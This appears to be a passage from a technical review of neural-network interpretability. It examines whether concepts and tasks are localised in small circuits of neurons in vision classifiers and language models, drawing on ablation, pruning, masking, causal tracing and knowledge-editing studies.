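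Masking core neurons always reduced accuracy more than masking random ones. The gap was largest in layer 5a of GoogLeNet, where masking core neurons cut accuracy almost to zero while masking random ones barely changed it. Retaining only the core neurons preserved accuracy much better than retaining random ones. The results of this retaining test were unstable with 4 or 8 core neurons per target, but the loss of accuracy was negligible with 20 or 24.

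These limits apply to each target neuron, so a layer that feeds many targets can contain many more than 16 core neurons. When Cao and colleagues enlarged the sets by half, using neurons that another method ranked as important, ResNet50 gained almost no accuracy, but GoogLeNet gained 25% at one layer, so 16 per target had not been enough there.

In these tests, the core neurons were necessary and, with a high enough limit, nearly sufficient. The controls were random neurons rather than the core neurons of other classes, so the tests don't show whether a class's circuit is specific to that class.

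Cao and colleagues tested the groups more directly in a case study of the "bee" class. Earlier researchers had generated captions for images that ResNet50 labelled "bee" and concluded from recurring words that flower petals biased the network. Because captions can reveal only a correlation, Cao and colleagues examined the circuit for "bee". They found three groups in the last block of layers, which they described as pink petals, green background and bee.

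They then examined images that the network had wrongly labelled "bee". To measure how strongly a patch matched a group, they divided each neuron's activation by its maximum and took the geometric mean, which is high only when all the neurons fire strongly. For values of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.01, the geometric mean is 0.2, whereas the ordinary average is 0.6. Because one weakly active neuron can lower the score this much, they used only the five neurons closest to the group's centre.

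Most of the wrongly labelled images scored high for petals and green background. When Cao and colleagues masked the neurons in those groups, the predictions changed drastically and were no longer "bee", while masking random neurons made almost no difference. The images whose "bee" score fell most when they masked a group showed that group's feature. ResNet50 uses flowers as evidence for bees, unlike the imaginary classifier in the first section.

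It's less certain that petals alone explain the effect. Because a neuron can belong to several groups, masking the "petal" group may also remove neurons that respond to bees. The images with the largest falls suggest that petals matter, but those images are extreme cases. A better test would compare the average fall for images of bees with flowers and images of bees without them.

### Granular Concept Circuits: forwards from an image

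*Granular Concept Circuits* (Kwon, Lee and Choi, 2025) starts from an image and looks for a separate circuit for each concept in it. It selects "root" neurons, whose activation for the image ranks in the top 1% across the dataset. From each root, it looks for neurons in the next layer that pass two tests.

To compute the sensitivity score, Kwon and colleagues set the source neuron's activation to zero and measure how much the activation of each neuron in the next layer falls. They count any rise as zero, then divide each fall by the total so that the scores add up to 1. If one neuron falls by 3, another falls by 1 and a third rises by 2, their scores are 0.75, 0.25 and 0.

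Discarding the rises removes every inhibitory link, so the method couldn't show how the two pathways of the dog-head circuit inhibit each other. Dividing by the total also discards the absolute size of the effect, so falls of 0.003 and 0.001 would give the same scores as falls of 3 and 1.

A source can affect a neuron that responds to something unrelated, so Kwon and colleagues add a semantic flow score. They list the images that most activate the source and those that most activate the target, then calculate

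semantic flow = images on both lists / images on the source's list

If each list has 50 images and 15 appear on both, the score is 15 / 50 = 0.3.

Kwon and colleagues set a separate threshold for each score. For sensitivity, they use a statistical model of extreme values to pick out unusually large scores. For semantic flow, they use the average score across the target layer, which can be very low. Suppose 950 of a layer's 1,000 neurons share no images with the source, while the other 50 each share five of its 50 images. The average is then 0.005, so a neuron that shared a single image, and scored 0.02, would pass.

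The search connects the source to every neuron that passes both thresholds, then treats each of those as a new source. It stops when no more neurons qualify. Repeating this from every root gives a set of circuits for the image. For a picture of a scoreboard, the search found 17 circuits in ResNet50, including ones that Kwon and colleagues described as sky, flags and a clock.

Each comparison involves only neighbouring layers, so the concept can change from layer to layer. A neuron can share images with the next one, and that one with a third, even if the first and third share none. In a vision transformer, one circuit for a picture of a cauliflower began with images of balls, flowers and hot-air balloons and later included turtle shells and cherry tomatoes. Kwon and colleagues interpret this as a concept of circular shape that gradually becomes more structured. The label "circular" fits the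 images, but the researchers chose it after seeing them.

### How much the network relies on these circuits

To test necessity, Kwon and colleagues removed all the neurons in an image's circuits and measured the logit, the raw score that a classifier converts into a probability. They compared this with removing the same number of random neurons, and with removing the same number from outside the circuits. The results are means over 100 images:

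| Neurons removed | ResNet50 | ResNet101 | VGG19 | MobileNetV3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 17.17 | 17.46 | 20.94 | 17.34 |
| the circuits | 6.41 | 6.18 | 12.93 | 12.95 |
| random | 15.66 | 13.80 | 19.03 | 15.01 |
| outside the circuits | 16.12 | 14.58 | 19.93 | 15.88 |

In ResNet50, removing the circuits lowered the mean logit by 10.76, compared with 1.51 for random neurons and 1.05 for neurons outside the circuits. Kwon and colleagues print these average drops with percentage signs, but they are differences in logits, not percentage-point drops in accuracy.

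For transformers, the measure was accuracy, because normalisation inside these networks can mask changes in the logits. Removing the circuits lowered accuracy from 76.6% to 58.5% in ViT, from 81.9% to 36.9% in Swin-T and from 62.2% to 23.8% in CLIP-ViT. Removing random neurons lowered the three models' average accuracy by only 0.8 points.

The circuits clearly include neurons that the networks depend on. But the search starts from strongly active neurons, while many of the neurons in a random set may be nearly silent, and setting a silent neuron to zero changes nothing. Rajaram and colleagues removed the most active neurons as a control, and this caused considerable damage. Without a similar control here, it's hard to tell how much of the effect comes from the links between neurons and how much from choosing active ones.

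Kwon and colleagues also describe the circuits as "complete", because removing neurons outside them did little harm. But they removed only as many outside neurons as the circuits contained. To show that the circuits are sufficient, they would have had to remove every neuron outside them. They also removed all the circuits for an image together, so the results don't show whether the "flag" circuit, for example, is necessary for anything involving flags.

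In a test on the last block of ResNet50, removing links in order of sensitivity steadily reduced performance, and putting them back in the same order restored it. The method of Rajaram and colleagues ranked links slightly better by this measure, but it produces one circuit, while the method of Kwon and colleagues produces several.

In a user study, 33 people rated the circuits on a five-point scale. The average was 3.65 for relevance to the image, 4.0 for covering its different concepts and 4.45 for representing what several images had in common. More than 90% found the connections appropriate, and 70% said the circuits captured more meaningful and diverse concepts than the Visual Concept Connectome did. These ratings show that the pictures made sense to people, but Kwon and colleagues give no ratings for random circuits for comparison. This matters because the workers in Park and colleagues'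 study often saw patterns in randomly chosen neurons.

The circuits can also help to explain a mistake. ResNet50 had labelled a schipperke, a small black dog, as a soccer ball. Kwon and colleagues found the circuits for this image in the last block of layers, then zeroed or doubled each circuit's activations. Zeroing a circuit that resembled soccer balls raised the "schipperke" score. Doubling a circuit for black objects, which they linked to the dog, raised the score more than doubling any other circuit. These results suggest which neurons pushed the network towards each answer, but they come from one example, and Kwon and colleagues do not report whether the changes corrected the label.

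### Whether shared images mean a shared concept

The methods use different evidence for a link:

| Method | Starts from | Links | Evidence for a link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept Relevance Propagation | one prediction | neurons | share of the class score passed back |
| Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits | images of a concept | neurons | activation × gradient |
| Visual Concept Connectome | images of a class | directions | how often a small step has the right effect |
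| NeurFlow | a class output | neuron groups | integrated gradients |
| Granular Concept Circuits | one image | neurons | effect of removal, plus shared top images |

Only Granular Concept Circuits requires two neurons to share top images, but sharing them doesn't prove that the neurons represent the same concept. A car neuron and a road neuron could meet this requirement, because the semantic flow score compares whole images and doesn't check where in the image the neurons fire, as Park and colleagues do. The sensitivity score helps by requiring the source neuron to affect the target, but the pair could still pass if the network learned to use roads as evidence for cars.

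The requirement can also exclude real links. A wheel neuron might respond most to close-ups of bicycle wheels, while a car neuron that depends on it responds most to whole cars, so the two could have no top images in common. The score therefore favours links where the concept stays much the same, and may miss those where the network combines several concepts into a new one, as InceptionV1 does when it builds a car detector from wheel, window and car-body detectors. NeurFlow can include such links because it doesn't require a neuron and its inputs to have similar patches.

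A forward search is more useful for concepts that several classes share. Kwon and colleagues found a "wheel" circuit common to tanks, minibuses and moving vans, and a radiating pattern common to daisies and peacocks. A search that starts at the "daisy" output might find the petals, but someone would also have to search from "peacock" and compare the results to learn that peacock feathers activate the same neurons.

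### Testing links instead of neurons

Removing a neuron removes all its outgoing links, including any that serve other concepts. Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Circuits*, argue that circuits made of neurons therefore show which information a network encodes but not the route that information takes. This criticism is slightly too strong for methods that weight their links, but NeurFlow's weights are estimates, and its main tests remove whole neurons.

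Żukowska and colleagues test each link between the components of a vision transformer, which are attention heads and whole MLP blocks. They pair each picture with a copy in which an image generator has painted over the object. For each link, they replace the signal from the original picture with the signal from the copy. If this barely changes the score for the correct class, they drop the link from the circuit. A component can therefore stay in the circuit for "zebra" with only some of its links. Because each MLP block contains many neurons, the method can show that a block passes on information needed for "zebra", but not which of its neurons provide it.

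Even a circuit with well-tested links may be one of several that work. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that many different sets of links can be functionally equivalent, and warns against treating any one of them as the explanation. The images researchers choose also affect which circuit they find. In *Certified Circuits* (2026), Anani, Lorenz and colleagues reran circuit searches on random subsets of the images and kept only the neurons selected consistently. For "African crocodile", this method kept a neuron for teeth and dropped one for birds.

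## What happens to a class when its neurons are removed, or when only they are kept?

If a network recognises bees with a small set of neurons, removing those neurons should impair its recognition of bees and little else, and keeping only those neurons should preserve it. Researchers began by removing one neuron at a time, and soon disagreed about whether the network depends on the neurons that respond mainly to one class.

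### Selective neurons and overall accuracy

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, measured how strongly each neuron prefers one class. They averaged the neuron's activation over the test images of each class and calculated

class selectivity index = (μ₁ − μ₂) / (μ₁ + μ₂)

where μ₁ is the average for the class that activates the neuron most and μ₂ is the average across all the other classes. A neuron that averages 0.8 on bees and 0.2 on the other classes has an index of 0.6. An index of 0 means that the neuron responds equally to every class, and 1 means that it responds to only one.

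A neuron with a high index may still respond to many classes. With 1,000 classes, a neuron that responded equally to 100 of them and not at all to the rest would score 0.82, because the many zeros reduce μ₂ to about a tenth of μ₁. A neuron that carries a little information about every class gets a low score, even though it can be useful.

Morcos and colleagues then set one neuron at a time to zero and recorded how much the network's test loss rose. In a small network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a neuron's selectivity and the rise in loss was only 0.095. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it was −0.428, so removing more selective neurons tended to raise the loss less. Most of that negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. In a larger network trained on the 1,000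 classes of ImageNet, removing selective neurons again raised the loss no more than removing unselective ones.

They also found that batch normalisation, a common training technique that rescales activations, lowered selectivity and made networks less dependent on single neurons. They concluded that highly selective neurons might even be harmful, and that explaining a network through such neurons may be misleading. But they measured selectivity only for classes, and warned that the result might not apply to neurons that respond to features such as wheels.

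### The same experiment, one class at a time

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, repeated the removals and measured accuracy for each class separately. In an AlexNet trained to recognise 365 kinds of place, they found a neuron that responded to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. Each class counts for 1/365 of overall accuracy, so a 23-point fall in one class lowers the overall figure by only 0.06 points.

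Removing a neuron for waterfalls cut accuracy on the "waterfall" class by 50 points, and more than half the neurons in the last convolutional layer lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points when removed individually. Some of this is due to selection, because the largest drop across 365 classes will look bad even for a harmless neuron. Zhou and colleagues therefore also removed random directions from the same layer. The worst-affected class lost less accuracy, so the damage does depend on which neurons are removed.

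They next removed neurons one at a time, always choosing the one whose loss most reduced accuracy on a given class. Averaged over the classes, accuracy on the chosen class fell by about 28 points after the first 5 removals and by more than 40 after the first 10, while removing random neurons made a negligible difference. A few neurons can therefore be necessary for a class, but they need not be specific to it, since the bed neuron mattered for several classes whose images contain beds.

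Removing one class's neurons slightly improved accuracy on some unrelated classes, which also helped keep overall accuracy steady. Kawamura and colleagues saw similar gains in their music test and suggest that the classifier had relied too heavily on the removed neurons.

The two 2018 studies agree about overall accuracy, so much of their disagreement comes from measuring different things. They still differ on whether selectivity identifies the neurons that matter to a class. Zhou and colleagues found that selectivity predicted the largest drop in accuracy for any single class much better than the drop in overall accuracy. In *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018), Barrett, Morcos and Macke replied that the correlation was weak, with a magnitude of about 0.22. Some selective neurons were critical for a class, but many were unimportant.

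Selectivity is more useful for predicting which class will suffer when a neuron is removed. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier on each neuron's selectivity for all 365 classes, using neurons from three copies of AlexNet. On two other copies, it correctly predicted the worst-affected class for 38% of neurons, compared with less than 1% for random guessing. What a neuron responds to is therefore a clue to what it is used for, even though strong selectivity is a poor predictor of whether the network needs it.

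Some classes are more fragile than others, so uneven damage alone doesn't show that a group of neurons belongs to a class. In *Under the Hood of Neural Networks* (2020), Meyes, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues removed a random half of the neurons in the first layer of a network for handwritten Japanese characters. One class lost 30.9 points of accuracy and another lost 0.4. If removing a "bee" group lowers accuracy more for bees than for wasps, the researcher also needs to know how much accuracy each class loses when the same number of random neurons are removed.

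### Comparing neurons within a layer

Morcos and colleagues' main figures pool neurons from every layer, and layers differ in both selectivity and importance. Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, argue that this can reverse the apparent relationship, an effect known as Simpson's paradox. Imagine four neurons:

| Layer | Selectivity | Accuracy lost when removed |
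|---|---|---|
| first | 0.1 | 5 points |
| first | 0.2 | 6 points |
| second | 0.7 | 1 point |
| second | 0.8 | 2 points |

Within each layer, the more selective neuron matters more. Across all four neurons, the selective ones matter less.

Amjad and colleagues ranked neurons in small, fully connected networks by how informative their activations were about the class, using two measures related to selectivity. They removed the neurons cumulatively so that redundant ones could not compensate for one another. Across the whole network, neither measure predicted the damage well. Within a layer of a ReLU network, removing the highest-ranked neurons usually did more damage than removing random ones.

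The paradox can't explain the whole difference, because Morcos and colleagues also checked each layer separately and still found no positive relationship. Batch normalisation may account for some of the rest, since Morcos and colleagues used it in their convolutional networks, and Amjad and colleagues found only a weak relationship in networks trained with it.

The same experiments show that the number of neurons sufficient for classification can differ greatly from the number that must be removed to prevent it. In the fourth hidden layer of a network trained on CIFAR-10, 100 of the highest-ranked neurons were enough for full accuracy, but about 250 had to be removed before the network could no longer classify. In the third layer, only about 70 neurons were active. Removing them disabled the network, while removing all the others had a negligible effect.

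### Training networks to be more or less selective

Removing a neuron from a finished network can't show whether the network had to develop selective neurons in the first place. To test this, Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, added the average selectivity index to the quantity that training minimises:

loss = classification loss − α × average selectivity

A negative α penalises selectivity and a positive α rewards it. On Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, reducing average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 raised the ResNet18 classifier's accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. Accuracy was still no worse than normal when selectivity fell to 0.12. On CIFAR-10, a related network lost only about 2 points when selectivity fell to a twentieth of its usual level. Rewarding selectivity hurt accuracy even at the smallest positive α, and the largest cut ResNet18's accuracy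 to about 25%.

The penalty might only move class information from single neurons to directions that combine several of them. To check this, Leavitt and Morcos searched for the combinations of neurons with the highest selectivity. These also became less selective as the penalty grew, except in the last two convolutional layers, where their selectivity barely changed. Those layers may still encode class information in directions rather than in single neurons.

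These results show that a network can classify images without highly selective neurons, but an ordinary network may still use the selective neurons it has.

Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, asked why such neurons appear. They followed ResNet-50 over 90 epochs, or passes through the training images. Selectivity rose sharply throughout the network during the first epoch. It fell again within a few epochs in the early and middle layers but stayed high in the last block of layers.

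They penalised selectivity in the early and middle layers, starting at different points in training. Penalising it from the start permanently lowered accuracy if the penalty stayed on, while starting after one epoch or later made little difference. They describe the selective neurons left in these layers after training as vestiges of the first stage of training, when the network may use them as a crude shortcut.

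The removal tests fit this account. Removing selective neurons from the early and middle layers did more harm at the start of training than later, but removing random neurons from those layers did even more harm at every stage. Selective neurons were more important than random ones only in the last block. But Ranadive and colleagues measured overall accuracy throughout, so some of the "vestigial" neurons could still be important to a few classes, as the bed neuron was.

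The case that neurons are necessary for a class is therefore strongest for selective neurons near the output. Localisation is also least surprising there, since the network is about to produce a separate score for each class.

### Keeping the path for one image

The opposite experiment keeps a small part of the network and switches off the rest. Wang, Su and colleagues (2018), in *Interpret Neural Networks by Identifying Critical Data Routing Paths*, did this for one image at a time. They multiplied each neuron's activation by a "gate", a number that could not be negative. Every gate started at 1, and they adjusted the gates over 30 steps to minimise

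difference from the original prediction + 0.05 × sum of the gates

The first term preserves the network's answer, and the second pushes gates towards zero. The neurons whose gates stay above zero form the image's critical data routing path.

In VGG-16 trained on ImageNet, the average path contained 13.5% of the neurons. Top-1 accuracy, the share of images for which the network's first answer is right, was guaranteed to stay at 70.79%, because Wang and colleagues accepted a path only if the first answer stayed the same. Top-5 accuracy, the share of images for which the right class is among the first five answers, is a better test, and it fell only from 89.99% to 88.54%.

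Switching off the 1% of neurons with the largest gates in each path, about 0.13% of all neurons, cut top-1 accuracy by 33.84 points. Switching off whole paths reduced it almost to zero.

Each path belongs to a single image rather than a class. Images of the same class had more similar gates in later layers, but some classes still had several kinds of path. For the tench, a fish, one cluster of paths came from side views and another from images of anglers holding it. Paths for similar classes also overlapped. Wang and colleagues altered a picture of a tabby cat so that the network misclassified it. When the network labeled it a "car wheel", its path in the later layers moved away from the tabby paths, but when the label was "tiger cat", the two sets of paths were too similar to tell apart.

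### Keeping one part per class

Yu, Qin and Chen (2018), in *Distilling Critical Paths in Convolutional Neural Networks*, looked for a single path per class in a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10. They scored each neuron by its average activation on the class multiplied by the size of the class score's gradient. They kept only the top 10% of neurons (52 of 512) in each of the last six convolutional layers, without retraining. They left the earlier layers whole because their neurons detect colours and edges that every class needs.

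The ten reduced networks recognised 98.6% of the images in their own class on average and wrongly accepted 11.0% of the images from other classes. Given 100 images of each class, an average reduced network would accept about 99 of its own images and 99 from the other nine classes, so half of its positive answers would be wrong. Much of the information that distinguishes a cat from the other classes must therefore be in the neurons that Yu and colleagues removed.

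They call the paths "almost exclusive". This can apply only to the late layers, since all ten classes share the early ones completely.

Software engineers have a different reason for dividing a classifier. If each class had its own module, they could reuse or replace one without retraining the rest. Pan and Rajan proposed this for fully connected networks in *On decomposing a deep neural network into modules* (2020), and extended it to convolutional networks in *Decomposing Convolutional Neural Networks into Reusable and Replaceable Modules* (2021). Their method has three steps:

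1. Find the part of the network that is responsible for one class and remove the neurons that serve only other classes.
2. Restore a limited part of the network's response to other classes. Without this, the module has no notion of a negative example and would give the same answer to everything.
3. Adapt the output so that the module answers yes or no.

Across CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, replacing the whole network with its modules lowered top-1 accuracy by an average of 1.77 points. However, to recognise its own class, a module needs some of the parts used to recognise other classes, so separate modules can contain many of the same parts.

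*Neural Network Module Decomposition and Recomposition* (2021) tests three modules from a ten-class network on their own classes and on one another's. In each test, half the images came from one class and half from the rest. The modules scored between 96.7% and 98.5% on their own class and between 43.8% and 45.2% on the others.

A perfect module would score below 50% when tested on a class other than its own. For example, a module that accepted only class 0 would wrongly reject every class 1 image in a test on class 1. Those images make up half the test. In the other half, it would wrongly accept the one image in nine that belongs to class 0, for a total score of 0.5 × 8/9, or 44.4%. The modules are therefore highly specific in what they do, but two modules could behave this differently and still share most of their weights.

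### Masks over individual weights

*Are Neural Nets Modular?* (Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2020) examines which weights a function depends on. The researchers froze a trained network and trained a mask that kept or removed each weight, with a penalty for every weight kept. For CIFAR-10, they trained one mask on all the classes and others with one class left out. A weight that is kept in the first mask but removed when "cat" is left out may be one that only "cat" depends on. Accuracy on the missing class fell heavily, so the network had weights that mattered mainly to one class.

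In one experiment, a network that had to add two separate pairs of numbers used largely different weights for the two sums, although the same weights could have computed both. So if we find a sub-network that performs addition, other parts of the network may perform it too.

### A mask can create its own solution

When researchers train a mask, they search a vast number of possible sub-networks for one that gives the right answers. The sub-network they find may work in a way the full network never did.

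In *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2020), Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues took a large network with random weights and trained only the choice of which weights to keep. The resulting sub-network matched the ImageNet accuracy of a normally trained ResNet-34, which is smaller than the full random network. The random network didn't recognise any classes beforehand, so all the sub-network's knowledge of them came from choosing which weights to keep.

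*Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways* (Khakzar, Baselizadeh et al., 2021) shows how removing neurons from a trained network can activate others that were inactive. Suppose neuron C computes ReLU(A − 2B), and a picture of a bee gives A and B activations of 1. C's activation is then ReLU(1 − 2) = 0. Removing B raises it to 1, so C can now help to produce the answer "bee", although it contributed nothing to that answer in the full network.

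To show that pruning can select paths containing neurons that were inactive for the image in the full network, Khakzar and colleagues wrote an algorithm that deliberately searches for such paths. It repeatedly removes the least important active neuron and never removes an inactive one. When it kept 10% of the neurons in VGG-16, about 69% of those had been inactive for that image in the full network.

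Wang and colleagues' method was much less affected, at about 8%, as long as every gate started at 1. With random starting values, its paths differed more from the neurons that were originally active. Khakzar and colleagues also generated images that strongly excited each path. For a picture of figs, paths chosen according to the neurons' contributions to the output produced images of figs. Most of the pruned paths produced nothing recognisable, but those from Wang and colleagues' method with gates starting at 1 did produce recognisable images.

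Khakzar and colleagues recommend choosing neurons by contribution, using integrated gradients or the simpler product of activation and gradient. Both methods give an inactive neuron a score of zero, so it can't enter the path ahead of a contributing one. However, they can miss neurons whose inactivity affects the prediction. If a "wasp" neuron stays inactive when the input is a bee, that may be part of why the network predicts "bee", but the neuron gets no credit because these methods treat zero as the neutral value.

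A mask's accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a concept was localised in the original network. The evidence is stronger if the same search fails on an untrained network, if the selected neurons were already active in the original network, and if removing them from the full network lowers accuracy on the class.

### Networks trained to have small circuits

Wilam's first study used a weight-sparse transformer, a kind of model Gao and colleagues introduced in 2025. Because nearly all its weights are zero, each neuron connects to only a few others. Gao and colleagues gave their models simple Python tasks, such as choosing a single or double quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they trained a mask to find the smallest set of units that could perform it, with every other unit fixed at its average activation.

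The circuits Gao and colleagues found were about sixteen times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar overall loss. In the quotation mark circuit, one early neuron detects that a quotation mark is present and another distinguishes single from double. An attention head later copies this information to the place where the string should close. The circuit could do the task with the rest of the model ablated, and removing its few connections from the full model made the model fail. Because Gao and colleagues could also explain each step, there is less reason to suspect that the mask created the solution.

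For a model of a given size, making the weights sparser worsens its predictions. Larger models recover some of the loss, but a sparse model needs roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as an ordinary model of similar ability. The circuits also come from small models performing simple tasks.

Together with Leavitt and Morcos's experiment, this work suggests that localisation is partly a product of training. Networks trained to avoid class selectivity can still classify well, while networks trained to have sparse weights can perform a task with a handful of units. A small circuit in a weight-sparse model is therefore not evidence that an ordinary model has one.

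### Finding a fact and editing it

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues looked for the part of a language model that stores a fact, since that would seem to be the best place to change it. Their method, causal tracing, is a form of activation patching. It adds random noise to the model's representation of "Louvre" in a prompt such as "The Louvre is in the city of", then restores the original activations at one layer and token at a time. If restoring the activations at some location brings back "Paris", the model may recall the fact there. These locations were mostly MLP blocks in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name, and Meng and colleagues edited the weights of such a block to change the fact.

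Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested the link between locating a fact in a model and editing it. For many facts in the language model GPT-J, they measured the tracing effect at each layer and how well edits to that layer worked. The two were almost unrelated, so a fact that tracing located in one layer could be just as easy to change by editing another. The two were somewhat related in one variant of the editing problem, but even there the choice of layer predicted success far better than the tracing result did.

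This means that a successful edit can't confirm where the model stores information, but it doesn't prove that tracing finds the wrong place. Every layer adds to the residual stream, so an edit can succeed by inserting a new answer before or after the point where the model normally retrieves the old one. The best place to insert information may therefore differ from the place where the model stores it.

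Wang and Veitch (2025) made that second point more strongly in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* They searched for the best possible edit at a given set of locations instead of using a standard one. In a case where earlier edits had seemed to support localisation, the best edits at randomly chosen locations could change the behaviour as effectively as retraining the full model.

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) defend a narrower use of localisation in *Mechanistic Unlearning*. They distinguish methods that look for components that preserve the output, such as causal tracing, from methods that identify the mechanism that looks a fact up. Edits to the lookup mechanism held up better when they asked about the fact in a different format, and were harder to reverse with further training. Hase and colleagues had mainly tested whether an edit worked, not whether it lasted. Editing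 any of many places may be enough to change an answer, but removing the underlying fact seems to depend more on finding where the model retrieves it.

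## Do examples of one task share neurons that other tasks do not use?

Necessity and sufficiency tests on pictures of bees can't show whether a group of neurons is used only for bees, because the network may also use those neurons to recognize wasps and daisies. Both tests also treat the pictures as a batch, so they don't show whether one picture of a bee relies on the same neurons as another.

The most direct evidence comes from language models and concerns tasks rather than concepts. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, compared two tasks in GPT-2 Medium. In indirect object identification, the model must supply the name that completes a sentence such as "After Ann and Tom had lunch, Tom handed the bill to". In the other task, it must give the colour of one object in a list. Of the attention heads that mattered most,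 25 out of 32 (78%) were common to both tasks. Merullo and colleagues concluded that the model follows much the same procedure in both, in which some heads detect a repeated word and later heads use this to decide which earlier word to copy.

They then made four heads behave in the colour task as they do in the name task. Accuracy rose from 49.6% to 93.7%, and later heads changed as expected from the name circuit. This is good evidence that the two tasks use a common procedure. The 78% overlap alone is weaker evidence because, as Li and Subramani point out, two circuits would also overlap if both contained parts that every task needs.

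### Measuring reuse and specificity

Li and Subramani ran a broader test with six tasks: two-digit addition, Boolean logic, indirect object identification, multiple-choice questions about an object's colour, and the easy and hard science exam questions of the ARC benchmark. They used two versions each of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, plus Qwen3 4B. For each task, they built circuits from 1,000 examples and measured accuracy on 200 others. They did everything twice, first with attention heads and whole MLP blocks as the units, then with single MLP neurons:

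1. **Score the units.** Each prompt has a partner with a different answer. A unit's score is the difference between its activations on the two prompts, multiplied by the gradient of the correct answer's log-probability. One method, EAP-IG, averages the gradient along a path between the prompts, as integrated gradients does. The other, RelP, modifies the gradient so that it passes credit back through the layers much as Concept Relevance Propagation does.
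2. **Build a circuit for each example** from the highest-scoring units, 10% of the total in the main setting.
3. **Find the consensus circuit**, meaning the units that appear in at least half of the 1,000 circuits.
4. **Calculate reuse**, the average share of an example's circuit that belongs to the consensus circuit.
5. **Calculate the necessity score** by setting the consensus circuit to zero, with a matched random set from outside the circuit as the control.
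6. **Calculate the specificity gap**, the accuracy a task loses when its own consensus circuit is removed, minus its average loss when the other five tasks' circuits are removed one at a time.

Suppose four examples have the circuits {A, B}, {A, C}, {A, B} and {D, E}. A appears in three and B in two, so the consensus circuit is {A, B}. It covers 100%, 50%, 100% and 0% of the four circuits, so reuse is 62.5% on average. If removing A and B lowers accuracy on the task by 60 points, and removing another task's circuit lowers it by 15 points on average, the specificity gap is 45 points.

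### Blocks recur and neurons mostly don't

| Units and method | Median reuse | Mean necessity | Mean specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| heads and blocks, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.7 points |
| heads and blocks, RelP | 78.4% | 0.11 | 5.4 points |
| neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 0.49 | 29.4 points |
| neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 0.50 | 26.8 points |

The same heads and blocks recur across a task's examples, but removing another task's circuit does almost as much harm as removing the task's own. Neurons show the opposite pattern. The contrast held when units were set to their average activation instead of zero, and the gaps in harm between removing a task's own neurons and removing another task's widened to 36.1 and 30.7 points.

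Part of the result for heads and blocks is due to their small number. Gemma 2 2B has 26 MLP blocks, and a typical EAP-IG circuit contains 20 to 24 of them, so any two such circuits must share at least 14 blocks, whatever the tasks. In Llama 3.2 3B, the consensus circuit for addition includes all 28 MLP blocks, so no random set outside it can match its composition. This makes the necessity score of 0.56 hard to interpret. The specificity gap is unaffected because it doesn't involve a random set.

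The neuron gap has a different weakness, which is that the circuits it compares can differ greatly in size. In Gemma 2 2B, the EAP-IG consensus circuit has about 170 neurons for the hard science questions and about 6,900 for the colour questions. A task with a large circuit could look specific just because the other circuits are smaller. But size can't explain the result for the hard science questions. Removing their 170 or so neurons reduced the model's accuracy on them by more than half, while removing another task's larger circuit reduced it by less than a third on average. Even that smaller loss is considerable, so the neurons are more specific than the blocks but not exclusive to one task.

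Two tasks don't fit the pattern. Removing the neurons that recur across examples of indirect object identification left accuracy on that task unchanged, and removing those for Boolean logic lowered accuracy only slightly more than removing random neurons did. Some of the models were already close to chance on Boolean logic, so their accuracy could not fall much further.

Li and Subramani also tested the features of a sparse autoencoder in Gemma 2 2B. A sparse autoencoder is a second model that rewrites activations as a sum of a few learned directions, called features. Mean reuse was 17.3% for features and 9.4% for neurons. Most of the difference came from addition, where reuse was 41% for features and 4% for neurons. The specificity gaps were nearly equal, at 28.3% and 29.7% of normal accuracy. The feature circuits had about a tenth as many units as the neuron circuits.

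The features help explain the odd result for indirect object identification. Removing the 256 features common to most prompts left the model's accuracy at 100%, but removing each prompt's own top features made the correct name far less likely. Li and Subramani infer that the common features encode the sentence template, while the features that pick out the name differ from prompt to prompt. The consensus circuit therefore kept the template features but left out the ones that identify the name.

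### Why so few neurons recur

A consensus circuit leaves out any neuron that matters to fewer than half the examples. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, found many neurons of this kind. In Llama3-8B, one neuron responds to subtractions whose answer is between 150 and 180, and others respond when, for example, a number is even or within some range. Each neuron slightly raises the score of the answers that fit its pattern, and the correct answer scores highest because it fits many patterns. A neuron for sums between 150 and 180 would be relevant to only about 13% of two-digit additions, so the consensus circuit would probably leave it out, however useful it was.

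Nikankin and colleagues instead ranked neurons by their average effect over all the prompts for one operation. Keeping the top 200 in each of the later layers, about 1.5% of the neurons there, was enough for the model to calculate correctly. Of these neurons, 91% fitted a recognisable pattern. Removing the neurons for one pattern lowered accuracy on matching prompts from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and lowered it less on other prompts. Low reuse across examples is therefore evidence against a fixed group of neurons that all contribute every time, but a task can still be localised to a small set of neurons.

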